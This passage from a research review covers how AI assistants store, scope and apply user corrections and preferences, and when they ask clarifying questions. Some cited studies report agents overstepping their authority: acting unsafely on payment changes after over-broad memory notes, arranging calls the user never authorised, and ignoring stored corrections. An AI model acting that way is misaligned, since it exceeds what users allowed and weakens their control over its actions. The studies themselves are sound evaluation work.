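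*COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for language agents, tests this weakness with tasks that closely resemble one on which the agent was corrected but lack the condition that made the correction right. The system reduced how often using memory made the result worse, from 27.6% of cases to 11.8%, and a further experiment supports storing explicit conditions with each correction. In ordinary tasks, it also succeeded more often than a competing system, although it found relevant guidance less often (76.9% of the time, against 82.4%). Retrieving more past corrections therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent uses them better.

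### Labels for how long a lesson lasts

A system can also decide a correction's scope when storing it, instead of waiting for the next task. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system from Huawei that sorts users' corrections into three levels.

- Task-temporary corrections apply only to the current task. The system does not store them as new memories, though it can use them to delete an old memory that wrongly turned a one-off request into a lasting one.
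- Scenario-specific corrections go into memory along with the conditions under which they apply.
- Long-term corrections go into memory without such conditions.

In the background, the system looks for corrections, including those a user gives the assistant without mentioning its memory. It then searches for related memories and decides whether to add, change or delete a memory, or do nothing.

In one example, a user feels overwhelmed by group plans and worries that cancelling makes her look unreliable. The system kept her preference for flexible, low-pressure plans general, but limited the advice about not sounding unreliable to messages explaining her plans to friends. After this change, the assistant correctly predicted that she would rather browse a thrift shop with one friend than join a board-game afternoon. Liang and colleagues note that one case does not show a general improvement,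 and they did not measure how often the system chooses the right level.

A single label also hides how uncertain the choice was. If a system gave the halved email only its most probable label, task-temporary, it would ignore the 0.6 probability that the next client email should also be short.

### Splitting feedback into separate rules

One message can contain requests with different scopes. In "Make this shorter, and mention Paris", the length could matter again but Paris probably won't. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGrain, in which a language model splits feedback into its smallest separate requests and labels each one "yes" or "no" for whether it should carry over to other topics. A program adds those labeled "yes" to a list of rules that the model reads before its next task.

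Wang and colleagues trained the model to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Part of the score starts at 1 and halves for every one-off detail on the list. They also scored the wording of a rule and its yes-or-no label separately, so the model can get credit for understanding a request even when it wrongly keeps that request.

SkillGrain had the highest average score with each of three small models on five kinds of writing, two of which were absent from training. It beat the strongest alternative by 1.61, 1.13 and 1.32 points out of 100. These gains are modest, and most of the improvement over an untrained model was possible without SkillGrain. With the largest model, the average was 77.0 without rules or training, 85.5 after training only the writing, and 87.3 with SkillGrain.

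Splitting the feedback seemed to matter, since the averages fell by about 2 to 3 points when the researchers had the model rewrite its rules as a whole. But giving untrained models the same instructions to split and label feedback did not reliably help, and two of the three models did worse with them than with no rules. On unfamiliar kinds of writing, about one in five of the rules that SkillGrain kept was a mistake, even after training.

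The feedback in these tests was much tidier than a real user's. A program compared each draft with the user's past writing and listed what to change, and a small language model turned the list into a paragraph. The researchers had decided in advance that matters of style carry over and that names and facts do not. Their instructions to the model give "Make this shorter" as an example of a rule that carries over. A yes-or-no label can't record a condition such as "short for clients", so unless the user states that condition, SkillGrain would probably shorten everything, which is the worst choice in the email example.

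"Shorter" and "longer" describe a change to a particular draft, so an assistant that keeps applying them to new drafts could also make those drafts too short or too long. In Wang and colleagues' example, feedback on one brief abstract became the lasting rule "Make the text longer with additional useful details." The rule worked on the next two abstracts, but it gives no target length.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) offers a third option between keeping and discarding. Its system, SLIFT, also splits feedback into parts, then treats each part as a change to the model's default behaviour, a refinement for certain conditions, or no reason to change, based on a comparison with the original request. Correcting a factual error changes the default, because an answer with the error was never valid. Asking for a kitchen analogy is a conditional refinement, because the answer was already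 acceptable without one. Halving the email would probably be a conditional refinement too, since a 240-word email is valid.

### Leaving unclear rules inactive

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built for coding agents, relies on what the user wrote. It first checks whether a message might contain a correction, then uses the recent conversation to identify what the message refers to. Next, it extracts the behaviour the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions or exceptions. It compares the result with its existing rules so that a new exception can change an old rule instead of contradicting it.

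Small differences in wording determine how long a correction applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates one for the project. If a user who normally wants concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference stays the same, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

When the meaning or scope remains unclear, TellOnce can retrieve up to five earlier excerpts from the session and try once more. If that fails, it keeps the correction out of the agent's instructions. This is the closest equivalent here to the robot not learning from a push it can't explain, although the trigger is an unclear request instead of a poor fit. TellOnce would learn nothing from a user cutting an email in half without comment, because it needs words to support every rule.

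Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions, written by taking 24 recurring requests and phrasing each in eight ways.

| What the instruction called for | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A lasting rule | 113 of 120 |
| A change to the current task only | 48 of 48 |
| A lasting rule, but without saying clearly when it should apply | Held back in 24 of 24 |

This is a very good result, though it partly depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions. The test also measured only how well the system reads a scope that the wording makes clear or deliberately leaves open, not whether it can work out what a user meant but never wrote.

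### Remembering a correction without obeying it

A system may judge a correction's scope correctly and still repeat the mistake. Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of giving agents past corrections in the coding tasks mentioned earlier, which included 29 checks of whether agents followed a correction.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
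| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules worked no better than supplying all of them. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then ignored it in the finished work. Others treated it as less important than completing the task. For example, an agent given a user's complaint that it had left debugging files behind again could still leave them there.

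TellOnce reduces this problem by turning a rule into a check wherever it can. For the debugging files, it checks the workspace before the agent finishes and sends the work back for revision if any remain. However, the jump to 70.1% reflects two changes to those rules, a clearer scope and a check. All 29 checks also came from one person's work, so the percentages could be quite different for someone else.

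In the broader main experiments, three simulated users corrected agents on a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the systems new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena supplied questions and file-editing tasks in which the available information keeps changing, and MemoryArena supplied travel-planning tasks. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

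| Responses that broke an applicable preference | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

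TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, with little effect on how well agents completed the tasks. Choosing the relevant rules again did little by itself, cutting violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points compared with giving the agent every rule. On ClawArena, checking and revising the work cut violations by a further 15 to 16 points.

These experiments show more about whether an agent obeys a preference than about whether it knows where the preference applies. A response counts as a violation only if it breaks a preference that applies, so an agent could follow a rule where it doesn't belong without increasing the number of violations. The researchers also removed much of the difficulty of telling lasting feedback from temporary feedback. When a simulated user mixed the two, the memory systems received only the sentences that expressed lasting preferences. The same language model,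 GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated users' feedback, learned the rules from it and judged the results, which may have made the feedback easier to interpret than a real person's.

A separate test suggests that scope becomes harder to manage as rules accumulate. With 47 stored rules, about 85% of the rules TellOnce selected for a task were relevant. With 497, this fell to about 70%, and TellOnce also missed 20% of the rules it should have selected. Someone who corrects an assistant every day could accumulate that many within two years. Some memory systems also lose limits that the user did state.

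### Permanent changes for temporary needs

A correction can be limited to a certain time as well as a certain place. A user who asks for larger text on a bumpy train may want the normal size back at the station. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, studied requests like this on a simulated iPhone, where an agent could look up facts such as the user's calendar before acting.

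In one case, the user asks the agent to reduce on-screen motion while they edit a video. The calendar shows that the session ends in two hours, but agents turn on reduced motion for the whole phone and make no plan to turn it off. Across ten models, agents made no plan to undo their changes for 64% of requests that implied a time limit.

Agents also made changes that were too broad. When a user needed to read small print on a PDF map, some agents enlarged the text in every app, which left the map just as hard to read. The phone's magnifier would have solved the problem without changing anything else. When a more limited tool was available, four models chose a general setting instead in 43% of cases.

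Those rates probably overstate how often agents fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and they drew these figures from attempts that the agent got only partly right. The models date from early 2026 or before and could not ask the user questions. The users were also making first requests rather than correcting earlier work.

The mistakes would matter more with corrections, because an assistant that stores a correction can repeat the mistake in later sessions. If someone reading in bed complains that a screen is too bright, a note that they prefer dim screens would be wrong the next morning. The assistant would need to record when the preference applies, or let the note expire that night.

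## Asking the user or acting on a guess

An assistant often has to write the next email before it knows why the user halved the last one. It then has four options:

- It can ask the user what they meant.
- It can act on its best guess, for example by shortening emails to clients.
- It can look for an action that is acceptable under every reading, such as a short email with the details in an attachment.
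- It can leave its behaviour unchanged, as TellOnce does when it keeps an unclear rule inactive.

If the assistant discards the lesson, it is still guessing, in this case that the user wants no change. In the earlier example of ten emails, discarding the lesson would lead to more mistakes on average than shortening emails to clients.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of inconvenience, in time and annoyance, and a wrong guess causes 5. If the assistant's best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing causes an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 10%, the expected inconvenience is 0.5 units, so it should guess. The two options are equal at 20%.

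The value of information is how much better a system can expect to do if it hears the answer before it acts. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. For a question q with possible answers y, they define it as

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the system's current belief, V(b) is the expected result of the best action under that belief, and b_y is the belief it would hold after receiving answer y. The system asks its best question if the question's value exceeds the penalty for asking. With a 30% chance of error, V(b) is −1.5. A reliable answer would raise this to 0, so the question is worth 1.5.

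However uncertain the system is, asking a question is useful only if an answer could change what the system does. For example, a user might want short emails to clients because clients read on phones or because clients are busy. Asking which reason applies would not help the system write the next client email, because it should be short in both cases.

A user's answer can also apply to later tasks. The table shows the expected loss from guessing when one answer would settle ten later tasks. Asking once still has a loss of 1.

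| Chance that the guess is wrong | One task | Ten tasks, if the user never corrects the mistake | Ten tasks, if the user corrects it the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

When a guess will be reused across ten tasks, the threshold for asking falls from a 20% chance of error to 2%, but only if the user never corrects a wrong guess. If the user corrects it the first time, the threshold stays at 20%. If the user has a one-half chance of correcting each mistake, a wrong guess spoils about two of the ten tasks, and the threshold is about 10%. The assistant therefore has most reason to ask when the user is unlikely to notice a mistake, such as a clause missing from a contract summary.

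*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that decides whether to ask a question by simulating both the answer a user might give and the correction the user might make if the system acted at once. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR running on a small model asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, while it rose with every other method tested. The same reasoning would lead an assistant to ask less about a draft that the user will read than about an email it sends by itself.

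### Can language models estimate the value of a question?

Dong and colleagues use a language model to propose a few questions, estimate how probable each answer is under each hypothesis, and re-estimate the probability of each hypothesis as though the user had given that answer. They then calculate each question's value with an ordinary formula.

The value-of-information method was tested on guessing an animal from 100 candidates, diagnosing a patient from 15 conditions, choosing flights, and shopping online. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so the method should ask more questions before a diagnosis. It did so in one pair of examples, which compared it with a method that stopped at 90% confidence. In the diagnosis example, the other method settled on a wrong answer after nine questions, while the value-of-information method continued to question 13 and changed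 its answer. In the animal example, the value-of-information method stopped well before the other one.

The next table gives the total score on the animal and medical games, minus the penalty for asking questions. The researchers tried nine settings for the rival methods at each penalty level and kept the best, while their own method needed no tuning.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival |
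|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The method did worse than never asking when questions carried a high penalty. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well on average, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. The method did better on flights, where it asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward as a fixed schedule of four.

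Without such a calculation, models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, particularly late in a conversation, and in which agents invented missing details instead of asking. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above "low", apparently because it used the extra effort to write a better answer.

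### Choosing which question to ask

Several methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy. Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.3 bits. A yes-or-no question can remove at most 1 bit, by splitting the probability in half.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tests a way of choosing which questions to ask on 150 shopping tasks. Each task had ten products of one type, such as phone cases, and a shopper simulated by GPT-4 who wanted one of them. The system had GPT-4 suggest eight questions, checked which products were consistent with each possible answer, and asked the question that would leave the least uncertainty (entropy) on average. After three questions, it found the right product more often than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself.

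The method assumes that anyone who wants a given product will answer a question in the same way. Answers about taste are less predictable. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn which films they like. The answer is hard to predict, so a system that looks only for uncertain answers would rate the question highly, but it reveals nothing about films. Their method instead maximizes the expected information gain:

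EIG(q) = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the preference were known)

H is entropy. The two terms are equal for the ice cream question, because knowing the person's taste in films would not make the answer easier to predict.

The first test of BED-LLM was 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category and another language model answering. These are the success rates with GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o chose its own questions | Questions that split the candidates evenly | BED-LLM |
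|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

The model's guesses often contradicted answers it had already received. For example, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. BED-LLM discards such guesses, and much of the gain depended on this check. Without it, the success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

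In a second test, the system asked 200 simulated users up to five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. The user profiles came from real people's film ratings. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model that chose its own questions, but the gain was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer brought no improvement.

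Information gain still doesn't account for what the system will do with the answer. The earlier email example shows how much this can matter. The assistant gave probabilities of 0.3 to "always short", 0.3 to "short for clients" and 0.4 to "only this one was too long". Of the next ten emails, four were to clients and six were to colleagues. Suppose the user answers accurately, does not correct later emails, and loses 5 for each email of the wrong length.

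| Question | Information gained (bits) | Wrong emails avoided | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was only this email too long? | 0.97 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Should emails to colleagues be shorter too? | 0.88 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Should emails to clients, and only those, be shorter? | 0.88 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Which of the three did you mean? | 1.57 | 3.4 | 17 |

Of the yes-or-no questions, the first removes the most uncertainty, but the second is worth more. The second is also worth more than five times as much as the third, though both provide the same amount of information. After a "no" to the third, the assistant must still choose between shortening everything and shortening nothing, so it would still make many mistakes. The open question is best here if it takes the user no more effort than the others.

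### Asking again only when performance drops

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which asks most of its questions at the start. A language model looks at sample tasks, finds ways the acceptable options differ, and asks about those the user has not yet addressed. It turns the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

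CLIPR then tracks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. In the main tests, it reviewed whether to ask again when accuracy on a batch of tasks fell more than 1.5 standard deviations below the running average. For example, if accuracy averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a batch below 74% would trigger a review. CLIPR accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the current one on the decisions made since the last review.

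Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with simulated users. CIPHER is Gao and colleagues' method, described earlier. GATE asks questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules.

| Decisions that matched the user's preference | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Tidying a house | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
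| Fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

CLIPR made up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations, its lead over GATE was only 2 points and not statistically significant. Participants also rated CLIPR as taking less effort than the other two.

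These results support asking a few questions early and keeping the answers as rules. CLIPR asks fewer questions, but the user still has to accept or reject every decision and name the right one after a rejection. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same, so it would treat a change of mind as a fault in its rules.

### When nobody can answer

A robot working alone may have no one to ask. When Losey and O'Malley's robot was unsure whether the laptop or the table mattered, it avoided both. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a more general approach, which treats a designer's written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the settings the designer had in mind.

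In their example, a designer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on land with no lava, so the instructions don't mention lava. The robot assumes that

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the known settings)

In an environment without lava, the robot would behave the same way whether the true objective penalized lava, ignored it or rewarded it. The stated objective is therefore equally likely under all three, so the robot stays uncertain about lava. When it later encounters lava, it chooses the path with the best worst-case score across the objectives it still considers plausible.

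Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground. A robot that followed its instructions literally often drove into the lava, while their more cautious robot reliably avoided it in the simple version of the test. The cautious robot also did well without a feature for lava, as long as it could use its raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled all ground as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target and caution couldn't fully make up for the information lost in that step.

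If a user has only shortened emails, those edits are poor evidence of how long they want contract summaries to be. It is safer for the assistant to leave the summaries at full length.

Worst-case planning can be too cautious, though. Suppose the penalty is 1 for putting an email's details in an attachment, whatever the user wanted, and 5 for leaving out details they needed. If there is a 10% chance that they need the details, leaving them out has an expected penalty of only 0.5, but a worst-case planner would still add the attachment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary.

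### What questions cost the user

Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, but a fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that agents working on several tasks may also compete for one person's attention. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on interruptions that found timing matters too. For example, an assistant could wait until it drafts the first email to a colleague before asking whether colleagues should get shorter emails.

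Questions may also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke one of the user's stated requirements.

People who answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because their recommendations matched their tastes and the others' were chosen at random. But among people who answered questions, 23% identified a mistake in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered, while 37% identified one in other parts.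 This suggests that answering a question about something can make people check it less. If so, asking makes any remaining mistake more likely to persist, which the usual calculation leaves out.

People may also not know their own preferences, or may describe them badly. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for choices between two options when the user's answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever option is right. Asking is worthwhile only if the system's chance of error exceeds the burden of the question as a fraction of the harm from a mistake, plus the chance that the user's answer is wrong. In the first example, the threshold was 20%. If users answered wrongly 20% of the time, it would rise to 40%, and a 30% chance of error would no longer justify asking.

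A system can check a user's answers against what the user later accepts. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user deliberately mislead CLIPR, CLIPR rejected 12 of 14 proposed rule changes on the kitchen tasks and only 8 of 13 on the tidying tasks, so the check helps but is not reliable.

A system that always asks has learned nothing that lets it act without the user. Suppose each guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error is as bad as five questions, and the user makes no corrections. Over ten tasks, guessing every time is on average as bad as asking five questions, while asking every time takes ten questions and asking once and keeping the answer takes one. Asking every time also doesn't guarantee better results. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly the same as a system that always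 asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave REVOIR examples of other users' preferences, it outperformed that system by about 6 percentage points.

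## When remembered preferences intrude on unrelated tasks

An assistant that asks a question only once has to store the answer. Many assistants use persistent memory, a set of notes about the user that the system places in the model's input in later sessions. A note can affect tasks the user never meant it to apply to. Unlike spillover from training, this spillover lasts only as long as the note does, because the model's weights stay the same.

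Suppose the user cuts the client email in half, and the assistant records the correction as "prefers short, concise writing". A month later, the user asks for a summary of a supplier's contract. The memory system searches for notes that resemble the request, finds this one because both concern business writing, and adds it to the model's input. The model writes a half-page summary that leaves out the clause on automatic renewal.

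The clause would have remained if the note had mentioned clients, if the system had not retrieved the note, or if the model had given more weight to the request. If the three errors had chances of 90%, 50% and 40%, the clause would be missing 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of the time, and halving any one of those chances would halve the total. The real risk is somewhat higher because a model can also misapply a note that states its conditions correctly.

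### The note loses its conditions

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 20 minor chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with something close to a correction, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note.

Five Claude models wrote 599 notes, and 93% were broader than the instruction. For example, one read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limits the goal to the task, but only 32 of 575 notes included that limit.

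The researchers then started new sessions with simulated tasks where a mistake would be serious, such as a change to payment details. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

This result could come from an error in writing the note or in reading it. The agent makes a writing error if the note covers situations where the original conversation doesn't justify the preference, and a reading error if it applies the note to situations the note doesn't cover. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues replaced the notes with full transcripts of the original conversations. The unsafe rate was then 10% to 60%. Careless note-writing therefore caused much of the unsafe behavior, but a faithful record would not have prevented all of it.

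A complaint can have similar effects. Other scripted users described a setback, such as a failed exam, after feedback had missed their errors, and said they were frustrated at being reassured. They wanted rigorous feedback that caught real errors, but with notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of a set of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Notes can also lose limits that users state outright. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls, and the user replies, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." They ran such conversations through two complete personal agents and checked what the agents stored. When OpenJarvis stored a limited agreement, it kept the limit only 4% to 11% of the time, depending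 on the underlying model. Hermes kept it 59% to 73% of the time. OpenJarvis extracts facts one turn at a time and has no explicit way to represent a limit.

Both agents also recorded proposals that the user had ignored. Between 86% and 100% of those records presented the proposal as confirmed information or a fact about the user. LangMem, a separate memory system, made the same mistake when it stored a preference for audiobooks read by their authors after an assistant suggested them and the user changed the subject to a passport.

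A user who cuts an email in half hasn't stated where that preference applies, so the assistant would have to infer a limit and store it with the rule. *COUNTERMEM* supports the use of explicit conditions with an experiment in which harmful use of memory rose from 11.8% to 34.2%.

### The note resembles the request

Memory systems often retrieve the few notes most similar to a request, even when none is very similar. *OP-Bench* tests the consequences with 1,700 items based on long conversations involving 20 users. Some of its questions are unrelated to the user's interests, such as when someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Other questions, which the researchers call baiting, look related to those interests but are not about them.

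The table shows how well two models avoided unnecessary personal references, with 100 as the best score. RAG is plain retrieval by similarity, while Mem0, MemU and MEMOS also summarize or organize what they store.

| Memory | Irrelevant, GPT-4o-mini | Baiting, GPT-4o-mini | Irrelevant, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Baiting, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 40.2 |
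| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 32.5 | 28.8 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 25.7 | 22.4 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

Adding memory lowered the overall scores of all six models tested by 26.2% to 61.1%. Those scores cover more than intrusion, since only about a quarter of the items test irrelevance. Over half test whether the assistant repeats itself, and the rest test whether it agrees with the user too readily. A model without memory also has almost no personal information to bring up, so its near-perfect score on irrelevance is unsurprising. But the size of the drop and the fact that plain retrieval did the least harm are both evidence that elaborate memory systems can make intrusion worse.

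A minimum similarity score would filter out the cooking notes when the user asks about HTTP. It would not help much with baiting questions, because the notes MemU retrieved for them had an average similarity of around 80%. *PersistBench* (2026) found that a single word with two meanings could connect a request to an unrelated memory.

Retrieving notes by similarity can also miss ones that apply. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants "USD" next to amounts of money. A later question about a company called Beta doesn't resemble that rule, even though the rule applies to the answer. The paper's system therefore gives the agent formatting rules from the start, and most other rules only when the agent reaches the kind of step where the original mistake occurred.

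One team tested its system on explicit corrections, using 71 scenarios in which an agent receives a correction while working on one subject and then works on another. On the eight scenarios about scope, the system scored 96%, compared with 65% for simple retrieval and 50% for no memory. One of these scenarios checks whether a rule wrongly carries over to a new case. The agent without memory and the final system passed it every time, while three earlier versions of the system failed it every time. The results are promising, but the same team built the system and the test, and eight scenarios are very few.

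Retrieval can miss the evidence that a user agreed to a proposal, even when the system has stored it. When Chen and colleagues examined A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes, 94% of its stored records still showed whether the user had accepted a proposal, but none of the material it retrieved did. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default going forward" shares few words with a later request about invitations, so a similarity search misses it.

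### The note outweighs the request

A model does not have to use every note in its input. *OP-Bench* measured attention, which is roughly how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. After adjusting for length, it found that the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but tests of the models' choices also show that memories get too much weight.

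Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built one such test, RPEval, which gives a model a request and a stated preference. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and an assistant that follows the preference recommends fast tracks.

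| | Correctly ignored one irrelevant preference | Correctly ignored all of three to eight irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |

The models did this badly even though they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The evidence is weak, because they tested only four models and the smallest did worst when given a single preference.

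Chen and colleagues tested whether agents respect an agreed limit when they act. Each pair of tests used the same history with one request inside the limit and one outside it, and an agent had to handle both correctly. After the agreement about Leah, all four agents arranged a video call with her when they could read the full history. Three of them also arranged one with the user's editor, Priya, without asking first.

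The best agent, which read the whole history instead of using a memory system, handled 43% of pairs correctly. The best result with a memory system was 38%. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would get at most about a quarter of the pairs right. When agents had the full history, at least 71% of their errors occurred even though they had the evidence they needed, so better notes and retrieval would not have been enough.

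When Vahdat and Vaezipoor attached a one-sentence justification to each rule, agents followed the rules no more often, and sometimes slightly less. They suggest that the model evaluates the reason and sometimes decides to override the rule. Overriding a rule would be useful when a task falls outside its scope, but the comparison did not separate good overrides from bad ones, so it doesn't show whether reasons help a model respect a note's limits.

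### How would this user have asked?

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy called RP-Reasoner, which looks for clues in the wording of the request. If the music lover had wanted a strong beat at bedtime, they would probably have mentioned it. The method applies Bayes' rule to the wording, as the flight-booking model did:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

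A language model cannot give the first probability on the right directly, so RP-Reasoner approximates it. It lists possible intents, such as "wants rhythmic music" and "wants anything restful". For each, it writes the request that a user with that intent would ideally make, and ranks the intents by how closely these requests match the real one. It also ranks the intents by how plausible they are given the user's preferences alone. It then chooses the intent with the best combined rank.

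The contract summary shows a weakness in this reasoning. Suppose short and full summaries start out equally likely, and someone who wants a full one never writes "briefly". If people who want a short summary write "briefly" 80% of the time, its absence lowers the probability of "short" to 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%. But users who expect the assistant to remember their taste have less reason to write "briefly", so its absence is weaker evidence that they want a full summary. If they write it only 20% of the time when they want a short one, the probability is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%.

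In written answers to requests with several stored preferences, RP-Reasoner reduced the average severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative. In one set of results, it used every preference correctly in 24% of cases, versus 7% for the next-best method, so most of its answers still contained a mistake.

The researchers also tried RP-Reasoner on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. That figure overstates the gain over running a model again, because an ordinary prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner. When the prompt reminded the model to check whether each preference applied, it handled every preference correctly in 13% of cases.

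### Checking the agreement before acting

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, keeps a separate record of what the user has agreed to. It works alongside an existing memory system and needs no further training of the model.

1. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. An entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, any limit the user stated, and the supporting dialogue.
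2. Before an action with outside effects, such as sending a message or making a booking, the agent finds the relevant entry and judges whether its limit covers the case. Fixed rules then allow the action or require the agent to ask.
3. If the action passes, the system retrieves six related exchanges from the original conversations and checks them for anything the ledger missed.

The researchers tested this with two models and five ways of supplying memory. In all ten combinations, agents acted appropriately more often, with the rate rising from 55–70% to 81–85%. Actions the user had not authorized fell from 22–57% to 8–13%.

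The evidence on limits is weaker. Using one memory system, MemOS, the researchers compared the full method with a version that made the same checks against the original dialogue but had no ledger. With DeepSeek, the ledger raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 37% to 57%. With Qwen, the share fell from 60% to 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the ledger, agents got about four in ten pairs wrong.

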